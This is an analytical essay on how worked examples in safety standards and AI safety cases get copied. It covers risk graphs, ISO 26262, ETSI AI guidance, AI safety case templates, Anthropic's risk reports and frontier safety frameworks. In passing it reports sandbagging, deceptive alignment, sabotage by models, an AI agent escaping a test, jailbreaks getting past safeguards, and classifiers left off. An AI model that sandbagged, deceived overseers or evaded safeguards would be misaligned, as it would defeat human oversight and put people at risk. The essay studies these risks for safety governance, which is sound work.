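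New guidance in December 2009 took these findings into account, and the companies submitted new studies. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, found that many of these studies still cited error rates from the standard's informative annex. Some claimed one error in 1,000 attempts because that was a mid-range value in the table, although HSE's specialists considered it very low for an operator. One engineer said his company had always used its error rates and he didn't know where they came from. Others used ignition probabilities from offshore platform blowouts, which are not much like a petrol vapour cloud spreading across a depot.

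Copying can also make a number look better supported than it is. Chambers and Pearson warn that when two sources give the same value, one may have copied the other's estimate.

So the second step in the chain does happen, at least in this industry. The third step didn't happen here, because HSE's assessors objected to the copied values and asked for evidence from each site. Copying also didn't always lead to a bad decision. Eleven of the 15 original studies recommended a new or replacement safety system, and Chambers and colleagues generally approved of such recommendations even though the numbers supporting them were weak.

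### The human driver in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 applies the same general approach to electronics in road vehicles. In part 3, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could control it. These ratings determine whether the event gets an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) and, if so, which one, from A to D (the strictest).

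A fault that turns the steering wheel at motorway speed could get the highest rating for severity, exposure and controllability, and so need ASIL D. If the engineers decide that most drivers could correct it, they lower controllability by one class and the result is ASIL C. Lowering exposure by one class as well gives ASIL B. These ratings are matters of judgement, so ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* gives examples in an annex marked as informative. The examples for controllability range from a sudden increase in radio volume, which almost any driver can cope with, to brake failure.

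The invented system in these examples is a conventional car with a human driver. Without a driver, it is unclear whose control engineers should rate. Warg, Skoglund and colleagues argue that the standard's method isn't directly suitable for automated driving, partly because there may be a vast number of relevant situations and partly because an automated system makes its own decisions.

The industry has also published examples. SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2015) gives a method and sample results, but only for collisions involving passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. An engineer working on a bus, or on a battery that might catch fire in a parked car, would have to reason from cases that don't match. There is no evidence like the Buncefield reviews to show whether carmakers copy the sample ratings and whether assessors accept them.

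### The chatbots in UK and ETSI guidance

In AI security guidance, the copying of example systems began with the ETSI committee, whose May 2025 guide reproduced almost word for word four scenarios that Sotiropoulos wrote for the UK government. NCSC-IE, Ireland's cyber security centre, invented two government departments of its own but included a mapping to ETSI's guidelines.

The chatbot also serves as a template for the other scenarios. One provision of the UK code requires organisations to train staff for their particular roles. Sotiropoulos sets out what engineers, security chiefs, risk officers and IT staff should each learn for the chatbot, but for the fraud detector, the model provider and the openly available model he writes only "Similar approach to the Chatbot App example". That may be adequate for training, and elsewhere he does distinguish between the scenarios, for instance by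 adding model theft and training data poisoning to the fraud detector's threats.

The scenarios leave out some difficult cases. The fraud detector uses only transaction data and explicitly avoids judging people's social behaviour, which keeps it clear of the EU's ban on social scoring. The example is less useful to a bank that wants to include a customer's location or browsing habits. None of the four scenarios is described as an agent, although both guides define agentic systems and list excessive agency as a threat. The nearest is a council chatbot that handles planning applications as well as explaining the rules. The age of the guidance probably explains part of this gap.

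Both guides are offered as an aid to planning tests and are meant to support future certification schemes. In December 2025 the underlying requirements became a European Standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). If certifiers build their tests around the four scenarios, assessors could come to expect systems that resemble those scenarios. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. The guides allow other solutions and don't cover how to verify compliance.

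### Examples required by law

Article 6(5) of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't *high-risk*. The Act imposes extra obligations on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure.

The European Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 and released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. The obligations for high-risk systems will apply later than first planned, from December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

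These examples are more informative than a list of typical cases because they include both systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft's critical infrastructure category covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. It excludes tools that only inform staff or improve efficiency, and those intended purely for cybersecurity. On that reading, software that shuts a valve to stop a water main bursting would probably be high-risk, and software that forecasts water demand would not.

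The examples classify systems mainly by purpose. A chatbot that ranks job applicants and an agent that does the same could therefore both be high-risk, even though the agent has more ways to fail. This should keep the categories from dating quickly, but a developer learns little from them about the hazards of a particular architecture. The draft discusses agentic systems separately, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and the Commission states that its examples are not exhaustive.

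The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow the guidelines. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance tools, advises that a company whose classification contradicts them will need "a reasoned file behind it". That would be the last step in the chain, where departures need justifying, but it remains a prediction until authorities start enforcing the high-risk rules.

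### Experiments on design fixation

People may copy an example to save time, or because following official guidance seems safer. Psychologists have found that people also copy when they have neither reason. Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, gave engineering students and professional engineers short design problems, such as a bicycle rack for a car or a measuring cup for blind people. In each of four experiments, one group also saw a flawed example design, while a control group saw only the problem.

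People who had seen an example design produced about as many designs as those who had not, but they reproduced the example's features more often, including its flaws. In one experiment, participants had to design a disposable, spill-proof coffee cup without straws or mouthpieces. The example had both, and people who had seen it were more likely to include them anyway. Both professionals and students showed the effect.

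Examples can also help. *Fixation or Inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples reused features from them and explored fewer kinds of idea, but they could explore those ideas in more depth and produce more original ones. A few unusual examples worked better for originality than many common ones.

The size of these effects can't be assumed to hold for standards, because the participants were sketching new products in a short session, while a company preparing a safety study has weeks, colleagues and usually a reviewer. Originality also isn't the aim of a safety study, and a small company may be right to copy a sound example. But the participants got no reward for copying, while a busy engineer has good reasons to reuse a published value. The direction of the effect probably carries over, and the Buncefield studies are consistent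 with it, although laziness or poor training could explain their findings equally well.

People in the coffee cup experiment drew straws even after reading that straws were forbidden, so a disclaimer that a risk graph is only illustrative may not achieve much. A more specific warning might work better. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005), in *Following the Wrong Footsteps*, found that people without design training copied less when the instructions told them to avoid the example's flawed parts. For a risk graph, that would mean printing "replace these four scales with your own" beside the scales.

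### The case for printing examples

Removing the examples would create a different problem, because people interpret abstract rules differently. Pearce and colleagues had seen separate teams reach different safety levels for the same system, and they cite other researchers who thought this very likely whenever a new team repeated an analysis. In the car industry, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues asked international safety experts to rate hazards using fixed rules for severity and controllability (*Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*). Using the rules made the ratings vary less, provided the rules were exhaustive or explained well enough to leave little to interpretation.

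This is better evidence for detailed rules than for examples, because the teams that disagreed about safety levels had the IEC's example available. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the fuel company consistently used 0.04 for three different mistakes.

Examples are good at showing how much work a rule requires. The UK code calls for a "thorough assessment" before an organisation builds an AI system, and a three-person team could reasonably read that as a demand for a formal risk management programme. Sotiropoulos recommends such a programme for the large enterprise in his examples, but he says that the small organisation developing an open model need only record its method of risk assessment on a wiki page. HSE's assessors evidently saw the need for an example too, since guidance HSE published after Buncefield contains a worked study of an overfilled tank.

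### A year at Unicorn AI

A longer story can show how several rules work together. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, published a blueprint for regulating the most capable AI models. *The Frontier Scenario*, also by the group, follows a fictional company, Unicorn AI, through a year under a fictional law based on that blueprint.

Unicorn passes thresholds for computing power and spending, and within 60 days it files a public framework explaining how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners moves in permanently. Later Unicorn gives 45 days' notice that it wants to start using a new model internally. A separate group of government evaluators then has 30 days to test the model before Unicorn adds its safeguards.

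Unicorn's own tests had put the model just below the threshold for cyberattack ability. The evaluators use better tools, get further and conclude that it is above the threshold. Unicorn thinks its existing safeguards are sufficient, but its framework requires more, so it stops the internal deployment, repeats its tests and adds protections. The story shows that whether a rule such as "apply stronger safeguards above the threshold" takes effect depends on the model, who tests it and how thoroughly.

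The story also lets readers put the deadlines in order and see a conflict that a list would not reveal, since each deadline looks reasonable by itself. If the evaluators start on the day of the notice and take their full 30 days, and Unicorn then takes its full seven days to respond, only eight days remain before the planned deployment. The dispute takes a few weeks, so the date would almost certainly slip.

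Another, less obvious problem is that the dispute over the threshold never becomes public. Unicorn publishes its framework so that outsiders can see what the company has promised, but they could read the promise without learning that Unicorn had ever had to keep it.

Like the fraud detector, Unicorn is an easy case in some respects. Its planned training run uses four times the computing power that the law specifies, so the story avoids disputes about companies just below that threshold. The evaluators finish on time, and Unicorn accepts their finding. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote both the blueprint and the story in which it succeeds, and states that the story isn't a prediction. The story is useful for finding gaps in the proposal, but it can't show that a real company would cooperate.

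Near the end, the regulator sets a minimum method for testing cyberattack abilities. Unicorn already meets this requirement because of the dispute, and every other covered developer gets 60 days to update its framework. One company's practice becomes a rule for the whole industry only because the regulator decides it should after reviewing evidence from many developers.

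## Hypothetical AI systems in safety cases

Unicorn AI and the government evaluators got different results when they tested its model for cyberattack ability, but neither side asked whether such tests show what a real attacker could do with it. A developer who writes a safety case must also justify the assumption that the tests show this. Since 2024, researchers have drafted several safety cases for hypothetical models to find out what that justification would look like. Two of them, one about cyberattacks and one about safeguards against misuse, are detailed enough to trace from the top claim down to the evidence.

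### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases for AI often use a format called *claims, arguments and evidence*. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as an item that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two.

A developer might claim that its model can't help an amateur break into a power station's computers, and cite as evidence that the model solved only 12% of a set of hacking exercises. This result is weak evidence unless the developer also argues that a model able to give such help would have solved more of them.

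*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two kinds of argument. *Decomposition* splits a broad claim into parts, such as one claim for each type of attack. *Substitution* replaces a claim that is hard to check with an easier one, such as one about a test score. Decomposition works only if the parts cover everything that matters, and substitution only if the test resembles the real situation, so each argument needs a side-claim that its condition is met. The paper also lists *defeaters*, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. In the power station example, one defeater is that criminals may have better tools for using the model than the testers did.

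### The 2024 cyber inability template

Goemans and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Their template sets out an *inability* argument, that a hypothetical model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. In 2024, developers relied largely on such arguments, sometimes without stating them.

| Step | In the template | What has to be true for the step to work |
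|---|---|---|
| Objective | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Someone has decided what is acceptable |
| Risk model | The model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The chosen risk models include the easiest routes to serious harm |
| Proxy task | Exercises in which the model finds or exploits a flaw, often to retrieve a hidden string of text | Skill at the exercises tracks skill at real attacks |
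| Evaluation setting | The model works alone, with some human help, or as a novice's assistant | Attackers would use the model in similar ways |
| Result | The score stays below the apprentice's level | The testers brought out the model's full ability |

The non-expert is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend, while the apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. The model gives the analyst *uplift* if it lets him perform like the apprentice. This definition does not cover a model that leaves the analyst's skill unchanged but lets him attack a hundred targets instead of one. Goemans and colleagues list this as future work.

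The developer ideally tests real apprentices, who can use only internet search, to find out what score an apprentice would get. People in a study don't have a criminal's motives or practical difficulties, so even this measured baseline involves some judgement. Goemans and colleagues also recognise that evaluators under commercial pressure could pick exercises the model is bad at.

The last row of the table depends on *elicitation*, the work testers do to bring out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools or extra training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Under the template's standard for the most demanding cases, testers keep trying until further effort brings little improvement. A government's hackers might still bring out more of the model's abilities, because they may have private data on software flaws to train it on. A model could also *sandbag*, or deliberately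 do badly on a test. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models.

All of this covers only conventional attacks. The developer can't write a list of exercises for kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters here: the harm might happen faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

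They also treat each claim as true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. The effect could be large. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

Parts of the template soon became outdated. It focuses on a model that helps a human attacker, and Goemans and colleagues called attacks by AI systems acting on their own speculative. That view became hard to defend in 2026, when AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests.

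### The 2025 misuse case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't rely on an inability argument and has to argue that safeguards keep the risk low enough. The top-level claim is that the assistant does not increase a certain class of risk above a threshold, T.

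Three claims support it. The first is that the assistant can push the risk above T only by helping novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, along a particular pathway. The second is that the risk on this pathway stays below T if the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will remain in place.

The assistant's safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests, identity checks, account bans, and *classifiers* (separate models that screen requests and answers). The developer also pays people to report *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting past the safeguards) and patches them every 24 hours.

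To test this, experts first write a set of harmful requests. A *red team*, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get it to answer these requests, and the developer records how much time each member spends. Banning the testers would interrupt the work, so the developer adds a time penalty instead, based on a separate test of how long it takes to get around a ban.

An *uplift model* turns these times into an estimate of risk:

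*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are prepared to keep trying, and *p(t)* is their chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

The safeguards count as a delay. Suppose a novice needs answers to 180 requests and can use three a day, so the project takes 60 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 90 days, he finishes on day 150, by which time many people would have given up.

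Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year and anyone who finishes has a one in ten chance of succeeding. Without safeguards, the project takes 60 days and 40% of novices would last that long, which gives 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 successes a year. With safeguards, it takes 150 days and 6% last, which gives 0.06 successes a year. If the project takes 250 days with no assistant and 1% of novices last that long, the baseline is 0.01 successes a year. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift from 0.39 to 0.05, or one extra success in 20 years. With a threshold of 0.1, the developer could release the assistant.

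That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of ten attempts. If there are really 30, the uplift is 0.15 and the assistant fails, even though the safeguards and the red team's results are the same. The red team cannot measure the number of attempts.

| Input | Where a developer would get it |
|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measured with the red team, then extrapolated |
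| Time lost to account bans | Measured separately, with expert adjustments for illegal methods that testers can't try |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant | Expert judgement, based on tests of the model's abilities |
| Chance of success with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| Attempts per year, time people invest, damage per success | Expert judgement |
| The type of harm, the pathway and the threshold T | Blanks for the developer to fill in |
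| One month to correct a dangerous deployment | A stand-in, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary |
| Three months before the risk passes T after a serious jailbreak | A simulation run with example values |

UK AISI, the government institute where several of the co-authors worked, sees the link between red-team results and a risk estimate as the key contribution. The link is useful because it shows where the estimate depends on judgement. But in four places, the only evidence listed for a claim or an assumption is "Expert assessment". Estimates based on judgement can differ widely, as General Electric's dispute with its regulator showed.

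Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical threshold because they thought that connecting test results to one would suggest more rigour than the field had. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Both positions are reasonable, provided that anyone who uses the model reports how much its results change with the inputs.

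### Changing the one-month reaction time

The arbitrary month matters because safeguards can fail after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak, one that works on practically any request and that the developer can't immediately fix. The risk takes time to rise because a novice still has to do months of work with the answers. In their example, the risk passes T after three months, so a developer that responds within one month has two months to spare.

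It is not entirely clear what the month includes. In the claim itself, the clock starts when the developer identifies a growing risk. A footnote describes the month as the time needed both to notice the problem and to deal with it. If noticing is extra, the calculation looks like this:

| Time to notice | Time to correct | Total | Outcome with a three-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 month | 1 month | Two months to spare |
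| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | One month to spare |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months | No margin |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | Risk above T for about a month |

So the conclusion still holds if the reaction time doubles, but not if it quadruples. The arbitrary figure matters less than it might seem, as long as someone notices the problem early.

Detecting a problem can easily take longer than containing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a few contractors at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had been open for several weeks.

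A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes a longer delay. According to Anthropic, the earliest of a group of incidents in its model tests happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The company started checking its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents involved a model's behaviour in tests, not a jailbreak, so they don't show how fast misuse risk would grow, but they do make the bottom row of the table look realistic.

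The three-month window could also be wrong. Clymer and colleagues say that one month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Their simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. The safety case calls this assumption conservative, based on expert assessment, but it seems optimistic. A widely shared jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have tried, which would shorten the window.

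### What has to be established again for a real model

A developer that borrowed the misuse case would have to start with its scope, because the sketch covers one class of harm from one assistant. A company may run a public model, an older model with weaker safeguards and an unreleased model that only staff can use, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the others.

The threat model needs checking too. If an AI model could also help a well-funded team of experts, or cause harm without a human attacker, then the claim that novices are the only important route is false. The risk could then be above T even if everything below that claim is sound.

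Assessors have to elicit abilities from the actual model, with the tools that attackers could give it. This is harder than checking a machine against its specification. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, whereas the designers of a conventional safety-critical system specify its behaviour in advance. Assessors also often lack an agreed correct answer to test against, so they compare the model with an existing system that may never have been certified as safe.

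The misuse case also depends on the deployment setting. It relies on bans, daily patches and, as a last resort, restricting access, none of which works once people have downloaded a model and can run it on their own computers. Goemans and colleagues say that a case for an openly released model would need more foresight for this reason.

Later changes to a model can invalidate a safety case. Lee and colleagues note that a business building on another company's model may not know when the supplier updates it. One way to manage this problem is to state in advance which changes would leave the argument valid. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would take harmful actions on their own, focusing on Claude Opus 4. The assessment was practice for possible future obligations. In the full report, Anthropic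 (2025) set out the conditions under which the assessment would also cover a later model, and found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them.

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that ordinary safety engineers would find these sketches strange. They work at the University of York and know safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They complain that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their long use in those industries, but leave out much of what the industries do.

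The largest omission in the AI sketches is development. They mostly address whether to release a finished model, while in established practice a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues compare an AI model with an aircraft engine. Engineers test engines, for instance against bird strikes, but they consider an engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed the final tests.

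Feakins and colleagues also find a structural fault in the cyber template. It supports its claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks with evidence about monitoring and emergency plans, without an argument connecting the two. Monitoring could help a company respond to a novel attack, but it doesn't show that there is no risk of one. An explicit argument would have exposed this gap.

Feakins and colleagues worry that safety cases of this kind could become "paper safety", documents written to confirm a decision already made. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases encourage bad reasoning and would rather see developers collect evidence. They respond that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

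Their own case study starts from the goal that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazards: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but doesn't. For each hazard, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, and give evidence for each stage.

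A separate example applies the reasoning to weapons. The training data is too large for a developer to remove every dangerous fact, so the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Some harmful requests will still get through, so the developer also teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then accepts the remaining risk or asks for more work, a role that neither AI sketch assigns to anyone.

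The case study is also a sketch, though. It is about no particular model, and its evidence comes from published research on various systems. It doesn't calculate whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which Clymer and colleagues at least attempt. The comparison with engines is also limited, because an engineer can usually predict what a design change will do, while a developer may not know what a training decision has done until it tests the model. A record of careful development would strengthen a safety case for AI, but the case would still have to rely more on testing than it would in aviation.

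The sketches already address part of this criticism. Goemans and colleagues call their template a "proof of concept" that does not guarantee safety, and say they deliberately focused on the decision to deploy. Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as one path among several, and their case includes red-teaming after release for as long as the assistant is available. This is a fair defence of the papers, but it wouldn't help a company that copied one of them without replacing the stand-ins, much as some firms copied the example risk graph from IEC 61508 without calibrating it.

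### Anthropic's 2026 risk reports

A company's argument about its own models has to deal with facts that nobody would think to include in a sketch of a hypothetical system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of its models, including those it runs only internally, but concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6. It addresses four kinds of catastrophic risk: sabotage by a model inside an organisation, AI that greatly speeds up research, and two categories of chemical and biological weapons. For each, Anthropic describes the threat model, the models' abilities and the safeguards, then rates the risk in words such as "very low".

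Unlike either sketch, the report also considers two risks separately: the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose, and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. It then argues that the company's work passes a cost-benefit test for society. Goemans and colleagues had left benefits out because they assumed someone else had already considered them when setting the acceptable level of risk.

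The cyber template depends on a test with a pass mark, and by 2026 some of Anthropic's tests no longer worked that way. Most of the tests relevant to automated research had become saturated, meaning that the model scored too well for them to reveal much about its limits. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, says that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The conclusion thus rested mainly on expert judgement, where Goemans and colleagues expected a measured result from a proxy task.

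The February report missed the most serious problem. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not been running on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the requests that the classifiers should have flagged.

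In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues support the claim that safeguards will stay in place with the developer's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. Neither would have revealed this gap, because no outsider was involved and no procedure covered the platforms. The red team's results would not have helped either, since they describe a system with its safeguards switched on. The gap took eleven months to notice and the window was three months, so even an instant correction would have come eight months late.

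Anthropic later searched the transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it now thinks other problems of this sort are more likely to exist. It also retroactively raised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low".

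This episode supports Feakins and colleagues' main point better than their own example does. Human feedback is part of developing a model, and a safety case that started with the finished product could easily omit the platforms used to collect it. But their case study lists stages and controls, not every place where a model runs, so someone following it might also have missed those platforms.

In the August report, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do harmful things without the company noticing. Many of its other claims about misalignment would fail if this one did, as Anthropic acknowledges and the AI commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He doubts that the company would notice, because it ran one test 141,006 times with accidental access to the internet and only found out during a later review. Anthropic's argument has the same weakness as the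 one-month reaction time, because both depend on somebody spotting a problem soon after it starts.

The report's core threat models don't include offensive cyber ability, the subject of the 2024 template. thezvi finds the omission odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

In the misuse case, the threshold T stays fixed while the developer tests against it, but Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's assessment is that its models may give some of these people significant uplift but don't meet the new definition. thezvi accepts that a company sometimes has good reason to relax a rule, but thinks it should need much stronger grounds when a model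 is about to cross the threshold.

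## From risk scenarios to thresholds in company frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic could change its threshold for novel weapons because it had written the threshold itself. Most large AI developers set such thresholds in a *safety framework*, a published policy on how the company will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had one when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The EU Code of Practice sets out what a framework should contain. To write one, a company starts from events that haven't happened and works out rules for what it must do before it develops, uses or releases a model.

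### From an imagined harm to a safeguard

Meta's framework shows most of the steps from risk scenario to threshold. It starts with a harm, such as an AI system taking over a well-defended company network without human help, and ends with a condition under which Meta would stop development.

| Step | Meta's example | Who usually supplies it | What can get lost before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
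| Harm | An AI system compromises a well-defended company network | Lawmakers or company leaders | How likely the harm may be before it is unacceptable |
| Risk scenario | The system breaks in, finds valuable data, and steals it or demands a ransom, for far less than criminals charge | Company staff and outside experts | Other routes to the same harm |
| Required ability | Solving complex hacking exercises like a professional | Specialists in the field | Whatever else the attack needs, such as going unnoticed for weeks |
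| Capability threshold | The model would "uniquely enable" the scenario | The company | Models that help a lot, but no more than a rival's |
| Evaluation | Exercises of the kind named above | Company testers, sometimes with outsiders | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
| Safeguard | Only a few experts get access; development stops if other measures fail | The company | Routes to harm that the safeguard doesn't block |

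The word "uniquely" means that if two companies develop equally dangerous models, each could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable anything. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had similar clauses, which let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors did. A company can therefore relax its obligation even though the imagined attack is just as harmful.

Governments have mostly left companies to decide how much harm is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented a process for setting this limit, and almost none had sought outside guidance on it. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI, starting with the need to define "the harms and acceptable risks".

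Companies may also keep the required abilities secret. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, reports that Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic shared the list only with selected organisations. There are good reasons not to publish such a list, but without it outsiders can't check whether the threshold matches the scenario.

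### The duties in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. Companies can show they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted its safety chapter, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

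Under Measure 2.1, a company lists the systemic risks its model might pose, considers their nature and sources, and decides which ones apply. It must always include four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

Measure 2.2 covers risk scenarios in a single sentence. The company must develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and it decides how many to write and in how much detail.

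Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company gathers *model-independent information*, meaning evidence from sources other than the model itself, such as research papers, forecasts, expert interviews and incident databases (Measure 3.1). It then tests the model, partly with open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour (3.2). In *risk modelling*, it builds on its scenarios to work out how the model could lead to harm (3.3). It estimates the probability and severity of that harm (3.4) and monitors the model after release (3.5).

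The company must also define measurable *risk tiers* based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The Code does not set the tiers, and a risk estimate under Measure 3.4 can be a single word, such as "moderate".

Information about incidents has to feed back into this process at several points:

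| Measure | What incidents should affect |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Serious incidents feed into continuous assessment and can prompt a full reassessment |
| 1.3 | Serious incidents or near misses, including those with similar models, can require an early review of the whole framework |
| 2.1 | Incidents and near misses inform the list of risks |
| 3.1 | Incident databases are one of the suggested sources |
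| 3.3 and 3.4 | Risk modelling and estimates must take account of the information collected |

Measure 2.2 doesn't mention incidents. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and attacks another company. Cyberattacks are already on the developer's list of risks, so the list needn't change. The developer must consider the incident when it models the risk, but it could do so and still keep its old scenario about a criminal customer. An official reading the Code as a whole would probably object, but could win the argument much more easily if Measure 2.2 explicitly required developers to revise scenarios after an incident.

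### METR's hypothetical developer

The evaluator METR wrote a framework for an invented company to show how a company might follow the Code. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines finished text with blanks for a real developer to fill in. METR states in the November 2025 version that it does not believe the framework "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

In one of its cyberattack scenarios, an AI system explores a power grid's networks, finds weaknesses in the control equipment, and attacks several substations at once. Major population centres lose power for more than a week, and the damage comes to "$X billion", with the number left blank.

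The relevant tier covers a model that can carry out damaging attacks by itself, for no more than hiring human experts would cost. To measure this, METR sets the tier at a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. It suggests using two public sets of challenges, Cybench and CVE-Bench, but warns that there is no clear way to estimate real-world harm from such scores.

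If the developer expects a model to reach this tier, it must first secure its systems well enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model. Before release, it must also check the identity of anyone who wants to use the model's advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse, and make its best effort to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

The developer's tests need not involve a power grid, so they can omit the details of the scenario that determine whether 50% is a cautious figure. If the attacker can keep trying without being noticed, five independent attempts with a 50% chance each give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the attack has five independent steps with the same odds, and all must work the first time, the chance of success is only 3%. Looking for a weakness in the grid's networks is more like the first case, and attacking several substations at once is more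 like the second.

METR's scenarios also come after its tiers in the document, although the Code deals with scenarios first. METR presents the scenarios as optional examples and doesn't derive the tiers from them. The changes between two versions of the framework suggest how loose the connection is:

| Topic | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | One tier, at eight-hour challenges | A second tier at 40-hour challenges, for campaigns lasting several days |
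| AI that carries out AI research | Tier at eight-hour projects | Tier at 40-hour projects |
| Sabotage by a model inside the company | A list of unacceptable outcomes | Adds signs to look for, such as 80% success on software tasks longer than eight hours |
| Coverage | Warns that the scenarios are not comprehensive | Also warns that the tiers don't cover every relevant scenario |

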